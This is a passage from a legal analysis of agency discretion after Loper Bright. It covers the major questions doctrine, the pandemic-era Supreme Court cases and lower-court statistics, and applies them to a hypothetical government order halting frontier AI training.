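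This view is mainly an objection to implied delegation, which Stephenson defends in a more structured form than Vermeule does. When a statute empowers an agency to take an official action, such as ruling on an application, and the agency cannot act without applying an imprecise term to particular cases, Stephenson would presume that Congress left the agency to draw the lines. He finds this presumption in *Gray v. Powell* (1941) and the newsboys case. The Foundation replies that the presumption would turn ambiguity back into delegation, and that the two cases may be anomalies. Stephenson makes an exception for lines of such extraordinary significance that Congress must have had a specific intent about them. An AI halt would probably fall within that exception, so his theory would not help the government much.

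*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the *Relentless* appeal, argues that flexible terms confer real discretion only in a grant over a particular subject, and that a general rulemaking clause lets an agency fill in only minor details. Christopher Walker, the professor whose remark gave Aprill her title, wrote the brief. He points out that Congress has given most agencies a general power to make rules. If "necessary and appropriate" in such a clause conferred wide discretion, most agencies would have it, and overruling Chevron would have achieved little. Congress would also have had no reason to write specific grants of power to define terms. Walker argues that Smith made a "category error" by finding broad discretion in the fishery law's catch-all clause.

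Walker also relies on the clause's opening words, "such other measures." Under a standard rule of interpretation, a catch-all at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as those listed. The fishery law's list includes carrying observers and paying for certain permits, but not paying the observers. The same argument could apply to an emergency statute that lists several powers and ends with "other measures."

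The warning that most agencies would gain wide discretion is somewhat overstated, since courts would still set the limits of each clause. The brief itself cites the fishery clause as a power to fill up details, so the dispute is over whether who pays for observers is a detail. The Chamber says it is not, because Congress expressly settled that question for other vessels. If paying for an observer is too important to count as a detail, then stopping the training of frontier models certainly is too.

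### Sorting grants by their subject

*Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025), by University of Minnesota law professors Hickman and Wildermuth, gives the most systematic version of the restrictive view. It sorts grants of rulemaking power by whether Congress told the agency what the rules should be about.

| Kind of grant | How to recognize it | Example | Review they propose |
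|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Names the topic of the rules | The health department must "define the essential health benefits" that insurance plans cover | Reasoned decisionmaking, within limits the court sets |
| General or housekeeping | Names no topic and usually sits among a law's administrative sections | The Treasury may make "all needful rules and regulations" to enforce the tax code | The court's independent judgment, perhaps with Skidmore weight |
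| Hybrid | Has general wording but sits in a section on a particular subject | The Treasury may make rules "necessary or appropriate" for a section on corporate stock purchases | Same as for a specific grant |

Broad wording does not disqualify a specific grant. Words like "appropriate," "feasible" or "in the public interest" give the agency more room to choose, but only on the topic Congress picked. Unlike Thapar, Hickman and Wildermuth do not require the word "finds" or "judgment," but they agree with him that implied delegation no longer counts, at least for agency rules.

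Their case is partly historical. In 1892, the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish someone for breaking a rule made under the general clause of a margarine tax law. It called the idea "a very dangerous principle." Five years later, it allowed punishment under a specific clause of the same law. Courts later treated both kinds of rule as binding, and Chevron extended deference to both. The EPA's "stationary source" rule in that case was based on a general clause. On this account, withdrawing deference from general clauses removes what Chevron added and leaves the older practice in place. By their classification, the statutes that Roberts cited are all specific or hybrid, which also fits this account.

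The Clean Air Act contains both kinds of clause. One lets the head of the EPA make such regulations "as are necessary to carry out his functions." If the EPA reissued its definition of "stationary source" under that clause today, a court would decide for itself what the term means and give the agency's view Skidmore weight at most.

Another clause requires the EPA to study the health hazards of power plant emissions and then to regulate the plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary." Congress named the industry, the danger and the study that must come first. Hickman and Wildermuth class this grant as specific, or at least hybrid. A court would determine the grant's limits and then ask only whether the agency had reasoned properly. Both clauses use the word "necessary," so that word does not distinguish them.

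The authors admit that Loper Bright never mentions general clauses as a category. But Roberts's phrase about rules that "fill up the details of a statutory scheme" sounds much like a general clause, and the Chamber reads it that way. The two restrictive accounts therefore differ on where the power to fill up details comes from, although both would keep it narrow.

Their scheme also covers only rules, but the government might impose a halt by ordering named companies to stop. Courts can be strict about orders too. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* describes a case in which the National Labor Relations Board ordered an employer to bargain with a union. The Sixth Circuit accepted the Board's facts but held that the order exceeded the Board's power over remedies, because the Board had improperly used its authority to decide cases to set the standard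 behind the order.

An emergency clause could be hard to place in the table. A power to take measures "for the national defense" names a subject, but the subject is so broad that it may guide the agency little more than a housekeeping clause does.

### Why flexible terms also bind

The power plant clause was at issue in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), from which Roberts took his phrase about flexibility. The EPA had found it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate the plants' emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $9.6 billion a year, but said that cost was irrelevant to the decision whether to regulate. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that "appropriate and necessary" was a broad phrase, but said that, read naturally, it "requires at least some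 attention to cost."

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the case to show that a flexible term sets limits that courts enforce. The case supports that point well, because the EPA lost even though Chevron was still in force. Supporters of the broad view can answer that the Court let the agency decide how to weigh cost. In 2016, the EPA considered cost and again found regulation appropriate and necessary, so the flexible term had changed what the agency had to consider more than what it could do.

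### "Necessary" and "deems necessary"

"Necessary" can mean indispensable or merely useful. Chief Justice Marshall took the looser view in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), writing that the word often means no more than "convenient, or useful." But he was interpreting Congress's own powers under the Constitution, and courts have sometimes been stricter with agencies.

In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), for example, the Supreme Court considered a law that made local telephone companies share parts of their networks with rivals. The law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider whether access to the proprietary parts was "necessary." The FCC assumed that almost any extra cost to a rival made access necessary. The Court rejected that assumption as contrary to the word's ordinary meaning, even though *Chevron* deference applied.

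The Supreme Court took a similar approach to a related word in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The statute required the FCC to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to pay for certain subsidies, and the challengers argued that this set a minimum but no maximum. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that an amount is sufficient when it is adequate or necessary for its purpose, so the word sets both. She noted that in 2001 the Court had read "requisite," in another statute, to mean "not lower or higher than is necessary." These cases give a judge good grounds for treating "necessary" as a limit, though they do not establish that a necessary measure must always be a last resort.

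The words around "necessary" can change its effect. Suppose the government orders a six-month AI halt, and the companies argue that security rules and outside monitoring would deal with the danger at much lower cost.

The argument about milder measures is strongest if the statute allows measures "necessary for the national defense" without saying who decides. Under Thapar's test, that clause gives the government no discretion, so the judge would decide what "necessary" means and could adopt the strict sense.

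"Necessary or appropriate" is easier for the government to satisfy, because it can rely on "appropriate," the looser word. A halt could be appropriate even if a milder measure might have worked. "Necessary and appropriate" seems to require both, though in *Michigan* the Court treated the similar phrase in the Clean Air Act as a single broad standard.

The phrase "as he deems necessary" leaves the judgment of what is necessary to the official rather than the court. A poultry inspection law lets the Secretary of Agriculture regulate the handling of poultry products "whenever the Secretary deems such action necessary" to prevent adulteration. A court would ask whether the Secretary had made that judgment and had sound reasons for it. The Supreme Court went further in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which involved a statute that let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem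 such termination necessary or advisable" in the nation's interests. The Court held that this wording left judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal under the APA, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims. A court would hesitate to extend that holding from the staffing of an intelligence agency to orders against private companies.

Even the word "deems" does not enlarge the purpose of a power or the kinds of action the power covers. The Secretary of Agriculture, for example, could not fix the price of chicken by deeming it necessary. But an emergency statute that refers to what the President "deems" or "finds" necessary would very likely pass Thapar's test, so the test is less of an obstacle to a halt than it first appears.

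### The constitutional floor

An express grant can still fail under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from transferring its legislative power. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is easy to meet, and the Court has found only two statutes that failed for lack of guidance, both in 1935.

The Court had a chance to tighten the test in *Consumers' Research*. The case concerned subsidies that help rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care providers get telephone and internet service. Every quarter, the FCC sets the share of revenue that companies must pay toward these subsidies, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022. A private nonprofit company helps estimate the amount needed. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the scheme unconstitutional because Congress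 had delegated power to the FCC and the FCC had delegated power to the company.

The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance about how much to raise and what to spend it on, and that the private company only gave advice. The challengers wanted a special rule requiring Congress to set a rate or a cap in laws that raise money. Kagan replied that under that rule, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would be valid, but one with real but non-numerical limits would not. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

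The decision was a defeat for those who hoped the Constitution itself would limit broad statutes. But the majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, predicts that lower courts will develop this idea of proportionality, which all three main opinions emphasize. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, think the Court now relies mainly on Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine to deal with excessive delegation, as Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence also suggests.

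The doctrine can matter even when no court strikes a statute down because, as the Chamber points out, judges sometimes read a broad grant narrowly to avoid an excessive delegation. Hickman and Wildermuth think this will seldom be needed for specific and hybrid grants, which they would presume constitutional because the surrounding text limits them.

Suppose an emergency statute authorized any measures the President "deems necessary for the national defense," and the government used it to order an AI halt. The AI companies would argue that if these words cover training AI models, they cover every industry, and Congress has set no limit. The government would have to point to limits elsewhere in the statute, such as a definition, a list of permitted measures or a stated purpose. Those limits might keep a court from striking down the statute, but the companies could then argue that the halt exceeded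 them.

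## The view that the major questions doctrine matters more than the end of Chevron

The dispute over which words grant discretion may not decide a case about an order as large as an AI halt. An industry-wide halt would raise a major question because it would stop the central work of an industry in which companies have invested enormous sums, and because Congress is still debating the subject. The government would therefore need clear authorization from Congress, as it would have before Loper Bright.

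The argument that the major questions doctrine matters more than the end of Chevron has two parts. The Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies on their largest claims of power while Chevron was still in force. Since 2021, it has also blocked three large programs whose statutes allowed an official to do what was "necessary."

### Large claims of power under Chevron

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that it could regulate cigarettes because nicotine is a drug and cigarettes deliver it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), thought this reading would have been plausible from the statute's words alone. But the FDA had told Congress since 1914 that it lacked this power, Congress had passed separate laws about tobacco, and the industry was a significant part of the economy. The U.S. Supreme Court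 concluded that Congress would not have delegated such a decision "in so cryptic a fashion." It decided the case at Chevron's first step, so it never considered deferring to the FDA.

In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Court did not apply Chevron. The Internal Revenue Service had decided that people who bought health insurance on federally run exchanges could receive tax credits. Roberts wrote that the issue involved billions of dollars a year and the price of insurance for millions of people, and that a tax agency has no expertise in health insurance policy. He reasoned that if Congress had wanted that agency to settle the matter, it would surely have said so expressly. The Court then read the statute itself and reached the same answer as the agency, so the government won without deference.

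The government faced a harder test in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The EPA had relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act for a rule that would have changed the country's mix of power plants. Its reading had some basis in the text, but Roberts required "clear congressional authorization" in major cases, so the ambiguity that had helped agencies under Chevron now counted against them.

These decisions make it unlikely that Chevron would have saved an AI halt. *King* is the best evidence, because in 2015 the Court was still deferring to agencies in ordinary cases and chose not to in a major one. *West Virginia* is weaker evidence, since by then the Court had not deferred under Chevron for six years. But lower courts were still deferring, and a halt ordered in 2023 might have lasted until an appeal reached the Supreme Court.

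### Four pandemic measures

The argument about wording rests on four large federal responses to COVID-19. The Court blocked an eviction ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), a vaccination and testing rule for employers in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), and the cancellation of student loans in *Biden v. Nebraska*. It allowed a vaccination rule for health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022).

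| Measure | "Necessary" wording | Action | Scale | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban | Regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to stop diseases spreading between states | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred many evictions | 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction | 6–3, blocked |
| Employer rule | An emergency standard "necessary to protect employees" from grave danger | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required vaccination or weekly tests | 84 million workers | 6–3, blocked |
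| Student loans | Changes that the Secretary "deems necessary in connection with a war" or national emergency | The Secretary of Education canceled up to $20,000 per borrower | $430 billion owed by 43 million people | 6–3, blocked |
| Health worker rule | Requirements that the Secretary "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients | The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required staff vaccination at facilities it funds | More than 10 million workers | 5–4, allowed |

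The three blocked programs failed even though their statutes contain discretionary words. The public health law refers to an official's "judgment," the loan law to what the Secretary "deems" necessary, and the workplace law to what the Secretary "determines." All three laws would probably pass Thapar's test, and the public health clause closely resembles the examples in Roberts's footnote 6.

Only the student loan case was a full decision on the merits. In the others, the Court decided on an emergency basis whether a measure could stay in force during litigation, and it decided the eviction case without hearing argument. The emergency rulings are good evidence of how the justices vote, but they explain less than a full opinion would.

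### The eviction ban

In March 2020, Congress banned evictions for 120 days from properties that took part in federal programs or had federally backed loans. When that ban expired, the CDC issued its own, which covered rental housing nationwide and carried criminal penalties. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the agency then extended it three more times. Three days after it lapsed in July 2021, the CDC imposed a new one in counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus.

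The government argued that the CDC could take whatever measures it deemed necessary to control the disease. The U.S. Supreme Court looked at the next sentence of the statute, which lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and similar steps. Those measures attack a disease directly, whereas an eviction ban only keeps some tenants from moving to another state, where some of them might spread it. Walker makes the same kind of argument about the list in the fishery law.

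The majority added that even if the text were ambiguous, the size of the claimed power would count against the government. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country and interfered with the relationship between landlords and tenants, which state law normally governs. The government identified no limit in the clause except that the CDC must deem a measure necessary. The majority asked whether, on that reading, the agency could order free grocery delivery for the sick or free computers for people working from home. Since 1944, officials had mostly used the provision to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles.

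Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the list ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary." One of the law's main drafters had told Congress that the list was meant to authorize particular steps expressly, not to narrow the general power. Nobody disputed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. These strong points suggest that the textual question was closer than the majority admitted, and that the size of the program strongly influenced the outcome.

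The majority also addressed the claim of necessity, citing *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case over President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The government believed the seizure was "necessary to avert a national catastrophe," but that belief could not replace authority from Congress. Officials who ordered an AI halt to prevent a catastrophe would likewise have to show that a statute gave them the power.

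### The employer rule

OSHA, part of the Labor Department, normally has to invite public comment before it issues a safety standard. The Secretary of Labor can skip that step if employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or "new hazards" and an emergency standard is necessary to protect them. In November 2021, the Secretary used this power to make employers with at least 100 workers either require vaccination or have unvaccinated workers take a weekly test and wear a mask.

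The argument in this case relied more on the major questions doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule was of vast significance and asked whether the statute "plainly authorizes" it. The majority thought it did not, because the Act concerns occupational hazards, and people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. The Secretary had used the emergency power only nine times before, and never for a rule this broad.

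The dissenters replied that the virus was a new hazard and spread easily in indoor workplaces, where employees have little control over their exposure. They added that the rule would last only six months, during which OSHA estimated it would save more than 6,500 lives. The majority said that weighing such benefits against the costs was a job for elected officials. The government could therefore have excellent safety reasons for an AI halt, and keep it short, and still lose because the agency lacked the authority to order it.

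The majority left room for narrower OSHA rules, such as rules to protect researchers who work with the virus or people in unusually crowded workplaces. By the same reasoning, an order to stop one training run because of a specific danger at one laboratory would be more likely to be upheld than a general halt.

Justice Gorsuch, in a concurrence that Thomas and Alito joined, addressed OSHA's claim that the emergency provision gave it "almost unlimited discretion." He wrote that the major questions doctrine defeated the mandate unless the statute clearly granted that power, in which case the statute was probably an unconstitutional delegation. He quoted the passage from Wayman about filling up details, which Roberts later cited in Loper Bright, and said the mandate was not a detail by anyone's account.

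Under his argument, the more broadly the government read an open-ended emergency clause to show clear authority for a halt, the more it would invite a constitutional challenge. However, only three justices signed that concurrence, and *Consumers' Research* shows that a majority still applies the lenient test for delegations.

### The student loan program

In *Biden v. Nebraska*, which Roberts wrote a year before Loper Bright, the government came close to claiming delegated discretion. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid during emergencies, and in 2003 it extended this power to any war or national emergency. In 2022, the Secretary used it to cancel up to $10,000 for most borrowers earning less than $125,000, and up to $20,000 for those who had received need-based grants. The government said that Congress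 had been vague on purpose, to give the Secretary "substantial discretion" when something unforeseen happened.

Roberts based his answer mainly on the verbs "modify" and "waive." To modify a rule is to change it moderately, and earlier secretaries had used the power that way, for instance to reduce the number of tax forms borrowers had to file. To waive a rule is to excuse people from it. In Roberts's view, the Secretary had done neither, because he had written a new program in place of the old one. The phrase "deems necessary" affected when the Secretary could waive or modify a rule, but it did not let him take other kinds of action.

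The decision is therefore weaker evidence about "necessary" than people sometimes assume. Roberts expressly did not rest the result on whether cancellation was necessary. He said only that the Secretary would face "a daunting task" in proving it, since the government had earlier determined that a pause in payments would protect borrowers well enough. For an AI halt, this suggests that the verbs and objects in an emergency statute may matter more than its flexible terms.

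Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine. He put the program's cost at ten times the economic effect that had mattered in the eviction case. Congress had considered more than 80 student loan bills in one two-year session without enacting mass cancellation. Roberts could not believe that the Congress that passed the 2003 law almost unanimously would have agreed that it let the Secretary cancel $430 billion in loans as a pandemic was ending.

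In her dissent, Kagan imagines a terrorist attack with a radioactive bomb in Chicago, after which millions of people flee, lose their jobs and still owe their monthly loan payments. She thought the Secretary could obviously cancel $10,000 for each affected borrower, and that Congress had given him the same power in every national emergency. In her view, the majority used the doctrine to undo a broad delegation that Congress had deliberately made.

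The ruling also has consequences for other emergency laws. Bloomberg Law's *Student Loan Ruling Undercuts Future Emergency Relief Efforts* (2023) reported that legal scholars and policy experts expected new challenges to relief under the same statute, because it gives the Education Department discretion without explicitly authorizing any one action. Congress often writes emergency statutes that way.

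### How much the doctrine adds

If the ordinary reading of a statute is enough to defeat a program, the major questions doctrine may add little. Roberts said that the text alone ruled out the loan program and that a court may give more than one reason for a result. The eviction opinion also begins with the text. But in all three cases, three justices thought the text covered the program or might cover it, and lower courts had let the eviction ban and the employer rule stay in force for a time. The most likely explanation is that the doctrine decides cases in which the text is arguable. None of the three cases shows what would happen if everyone agreed that the ordinary meaning of a statute covered a very large program.

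Barrett's concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* treats the major questions doctrine as common sense about context, which fits well with Loper Bright. She rejected the version, held by some judges and scholars, in which a court demands unmistakable words even when the agency has the better reading of the statute. If a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun, most people would not think those broad words cover two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. They would think so if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter.

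On this account, the court still looks for the best reading of the statute and treats the size of the claimed power as part of the evidence. This may be the best way to reconcile Roberts's two remarks in Loper Bright about flexible and vague terms. A reader can read a word like "appropriate" as granting discretion and still expect that discretion to cover only matters of the usual size for that statute.

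An AI halt would also be somewhat easier to defend under Barrett's version. The law would not need to name AI, and the government could rely on context, such as similar earlier orders under the same law. But Barrett wrote only for herself, and she too voted to block all three programs.

### Why the health worker rule survived

On the day it blocked the employer rule, the Court allowed HHS to require vaccination at facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programs mainly for older and poorer people. The rule exempted staff who had medical or religious reasons or worked entirely from home. One provision behind it lets the Secretary issue rules "necessary to the efficient administration" of his functions, according to Justia. Hickman and Wildermuth would probably call that a general clause. The other provision, quoted in CSG West's summary of the case (2022),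 grants the more specific power over patient health and safety shown in the table.

The majority found the rule similar to what HHS already did. HHS had long set conditions for facilities to receive federal money, including, for certain providers, a program to prevent and control infections. Vaccination requirements were also common in health care. The Heritage Foundation's *Unpacking Supreme Court Justices’ Reasoning in Vaccine Mandate Decisions* quotes the Court's statement that a pandemic is no reason to limit "authorities the agency has long been recognized to have."

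Scale does not clearly distinguish this rule from the agency actions that lost in court. The rule was much smaller than the employer rule, but SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, reported that it applied to more than 10 million workers, which is more than the lowest estimate of the number of tenants at risk of eviction.

Whether the action fit the agency's usual work explains more. HHS was protecting patients in facilities that it paid for, while the CDC was regulating landlords and OSHA was regulating a risk that people also faced outside work. But the Secretary of Education lost even though student loans are plainly his department's business, as Kagan pointed out, and Barrett agreed that he was not acting entirely outside his usual domain. He lost partly because no secretary had used the emergency power for anything close to mass cancellation. HHS could show that infection control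 was its job and that it had imposed related conditions for years.

HHS may also have had an easier case because its rule was a condition on federal money. A hospital could in theory give up the money and ignore the rule, although few could afford to. But the government could not rely on this difference in a later case, because Roberts refused in *Biden v. Nebraska* to exempt government benefits from the major questions doctrine.

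Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted for the HHS vaccination rule and against the other one. Four justices voted against both rules, and three voted for both. An agency that modeled a new rule on the HHS rule would therefore be relying on a distinction that seven of the nine justices did not accept.

An industry-wide AI halt would look more like the measures that failed, because it would be very large and the government could not present it as the latest in a series of similar orders. Whether it fitted the agency's usual work would depend on which agency issued it. A department that already policed security at computing sites would have a better argument than one that had only collected statistics about them. An emergency would not be enough by itself, since all four measures responded to the same pandemic and some still failed. Statutes about foreign threats may call for a different approach,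 an issue that arose in the tariff case *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

### What the end of Chevron changes for AI

Justice Kagan thought the end of Chevron would matter a great deal for AI. *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* (Amon, 2024) reports that she returned to the subject several times when the Court heard argument in *Loper Bright* and *Relentless* in January 2024. We "don't even know what the questions are about AI," she said, let alone the answers. She worried about the government's ability to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of AI. Her dissent in June listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters in which judges would now have a commanding role.

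Her concern is hard to dismiss, because if Congress cannot yet tell what the questions are, any law it passes about AI will have gaps that someone will have to fill. The pandemic cases do not resolve it, because they were about very large programs, and most of the decisions needed to run an AI law would be much smaller.

Bullock (2024) discussed those smaller decisions in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, a month before the ruling. His example was a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. A trade association argued that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable,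 so it deferred. Without Chevron, the court would have had to decide for itself which motors counted as small.

Bullock predicted that companies would win more such cases and that agencies would become more cautious about contested readings, resulting in fewer and weaker rules. He expected the effect to be especially strong for AI, because courts had deferred most readily on technical subjects that changed quickly, and because agencies would often have to apply old statutes to systems that nobody had imagined when Congress wrote the laws. His example was the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," a phrase from 1938.

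He was right that the Court would overrule Chevron, but the second herring ruling and the Center for Progressive Reform's account of the lower courts suggest that results have changed less than he expected. The electric motor decision remains precedent. None of this shows whether agencies have become more cautious, which would be hard to measure because nobody can count the rules an agency decided not to propose.

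The end of Chevron may also disrupt AI regulation less than Bullock expected. Amon points out that other fields, such as environmental law, had decades of agency action that relied on Chevron, while AI regulation was just beginning. Agencies had less to lose, and Congress could write new AI laws knowing that courts would not defer to agencies on ambiguous words. But Amon expects judges to define terms such as "foundation models" and "high-risk" uses if Congress leaves them unclear.

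Definitions like these could matter even for a halt that Congress had clearly authorized. If a new law let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the "training" of frontier models for ninety days, the major questions doctrine would no longer be much of an obstacle. But a company might spend the ninety days fine-tuning a finished model (adjusting it with additional data) and argue that this is not training. The Secretary's broader reading would probably have won under Chevron, but now a judge would decide. Congress could avoid the problem by telling the Secretary to define "training," much as Bullock suggests that it let the Commerce Department define "frontier model."

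If an agency used an existing statute to order one company to stop one training run until it fixed a security flaw, the company would have trouble calling that a major question. It would argue about what the statute's words meant, and it would no longer have to overcome Chevron deference. The end of Chevron therefore matters most when the major questions doctrine would not block an order, either because the order is small or because Congress has clearly authorized it.

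The decision could also push agencies toward informal pressure. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, an AI policy newsletter issue, supports the ruling but warns of this effect. Its example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their very large training runs and safety practices to the Commerce Department. An official who received such a report might ask the company to delay releasing the model. Only the company could sue, and it might prefer to stay on good terms with the department. Such a request is not an AI halt, but officials who doubted they could defend a halt in court might well try it first.

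## What courts and ordinary readers treat as a grant of discretion

Thapar, Goodson and Vermeule disagree about how explicit a statute must be to give an agency discretion. By the summer of 2026, judges had applied Loper Bright often enough for researchers to count the results, and three scholars had asked members of the public the same question.

### How agencies fared in the lower courts

James Goodwin and Federico Holm of the Center for Progressive Reform studied 91 lower-court rulings from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. They chose cases in which the court engaged substantively with at least one part of the new approach, though they do not explain how they searched. They counted a case as a win for the agency if the court agreed with its reading of the statute, even though in a few of those cases the court struck down the rule for another reason.

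Agencies won 52 of the 91 cases, but their success varied greatly with the point that decided the case.

| What decided the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron still controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The court found the term unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The court found that Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 (55%) |
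| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Outside the 18 delegation cases, agencies won about half (36 of 73). Goodwin and Holm therefore advise agencies to argue that the key term in a statute confers discretion, and opponents to argue that it is unambiguous.

The 89 percent win rate covers only cases in which the judge found a delegation, so it is not the chance that an agency claiming discretion will win. A judge who finds a delegation has already settled the main legal question in the agency's favor and has only the delegation's boundaries and the agency's reasoning left to review. Cases in which the agency argued for a delegation and the judge disagreed are in another row of the table.

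Courts found a delegation in about one case in five. The Congressional Research Service had suggested in 2024 that courts might find delegations more readily once Chevron was gone, and Vermeule expected them to do so in a large share of cases. Courts do find delegations, but far too rarely to recreate Chevron deference.

Goodwin and Holm do not sort the 18 cases by wording, so their count does not show how many rested on an express power to define a term and how many on a word like "appropriate." They list some terms, including "offense" and "crime of child abuse," that courts could arguably have treated as grants of discretion but did not. These are weak examples. "Crime of child abuse" is a category that a court can interpret, like "season" in the boating statute, and the phrase does not leave a choice to anyone.

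The overall rate of 57 percent is well below the 77.4 percent that agencies achieved under Chevron, according to a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker that Goodwin and Holm cite. The same study put agencies' success under Skidmore at 56 percent. The drop from the Chevron rate seems inconsistent with the consensus Goodwin and Holm report, that Loper Bright has changed rhetoric more than results. But the comparison is rough, because agencies and their opponents choose their cases differently when the rules change. A Justice Department attorney gave a more favorable account in January 2026, saying that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, according to *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero 2026).

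Goodwin and Holm are not neutral observers. In *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, a Center for Progressive Reform blog post that accompanied the study, Goodwin calls the decision "anti-democratic" and the justices "oligarchs in black robes." In October 2026, he and Holm published a second article with Arvind Salem, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright*, which uses 83 of the 91 cases. They argue that judges can find that a statute confers discretion when they like a rule and call the same term unambiguous when they don't. They see signs that judges are doing this but admit they have too little data for a firm conclusion.

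Ryan Mulvey takes the opposing view of the same numbers in *De Novo Review Is Working* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026). He thinks agencies are losing more often because Chevron had encouraged them to exceed their powers. He also objects that Loper Bright does not require a judge to decide whether a term is ambiguous before looking for its best reading. He is right about the opinion, and accepting his objection would merge two rows of the table, since in both the court decided what the words meant. Agencies won 31 of the 68 cases in those rows, or 46 percent. The gap in agencies' win rates between cases with and without a delegation is therefore wide on either account.

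Mulvey concedes that determined judges could "manipulatively identify" delegations to bring back something like Chevron. Both sides therefore accept that judges have some freedom in deciding what counts as a delegation. In a case about an AI halt, a judge's view of the danger, or of the government's motives, could affect whether the judge read "necessary" as a grant of discretion or a limit on it.

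### Two wage rules in the Fifth Circuit

Two rulings from 2024 allow a closer comparison because both came from the Fifth Circuit and concerned Labor Department rules under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and requires overtime pay. *DOL's Post-Chevron Tactic Has Mixed Results* (Kutner, 2024) described the department's defense of the two rules as only partly successful.

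The department lost *Restaurant Law Center v. Department of Labor*. The Act lets an employer pay a lower cash wage to a "tipped employee," which it defines as someone engaged in an occupation that regularly brings in more than $30 a month in tips. In 2021, the department required employers to pay the full minimum wage for time spent on tasks that support tipped work but earn no tips, such as setting tables, beyond 20 percent of the week's hours or 30 minutes at a stretch. The trial court upheld the rule under Chevron. The Fifth Circuit struck it down because Congress had defined a tipped employee by occupation, while the rule broke the occupation into separate tasks. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, uses the case as an example of how Loper Bright changed the law.

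The department won the other case, *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (Elrod, 2024), before a three-judge panel. The Act exempts people who work in "a bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity" from its wage and overtime rules, and it lets the Secretary of Labor define and delimit those terms. Since 1938, the department has required a minimum salary for the exemption. In 2019, it raised the minimum from $455 a week to $684. Robert Mayfield, who runs thirteen fast-food restaurants in Austin, Texas, said the increase left him too little money for bonuses to his best managers. He argued that the department could not use salary at all, because the exemption refers only to the kind of work a person does. He did not dispute the amount.

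Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod answered that Congress had explicitly given the department power to define the exemption, so the court only had to decide whether a salary test fell within that power. She consulted dictionaries for "define" and "delimit" and reasoned that a definition can combine several characteristics, as "bachelor" combines sex and marital status. She added that "executive" suggests a certain rank and that salary is a reasonable sign of rank. Mayfield pointed out that Congress had written a salary requirement into the Act's exemption for baseball players but not into this one. Elrod replied that Congress may omit a requirement and still let the agency add it.

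In both rules, the department had added a number that Congress had not written, a salary in one and a share of working time in the other. The results most likely differed because Congress had defined "tipped employee" itself but had told the Secretary to define "executive." Roberts had also cited nearly the same words, from another exemption in the Act, as an express delegation. But two cases are too few to isolate the effect of that wording, because the salary test was also over eighty years old and Elrod thought it matched the statutory terms well.

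In Mayfield, Elrod wrote that the department's interpretation was the best one "without reliance on deference of any kind," and she wondered what Skidmore could still add if a court must always adopt the best reading. Her approach fits Loper Bright closely. The court decided for itself that the power to define included the power to use salary, and it left the choice of $684 to the department. OCWR instead describes Mayfield as a case in which discretion led the court to defer.

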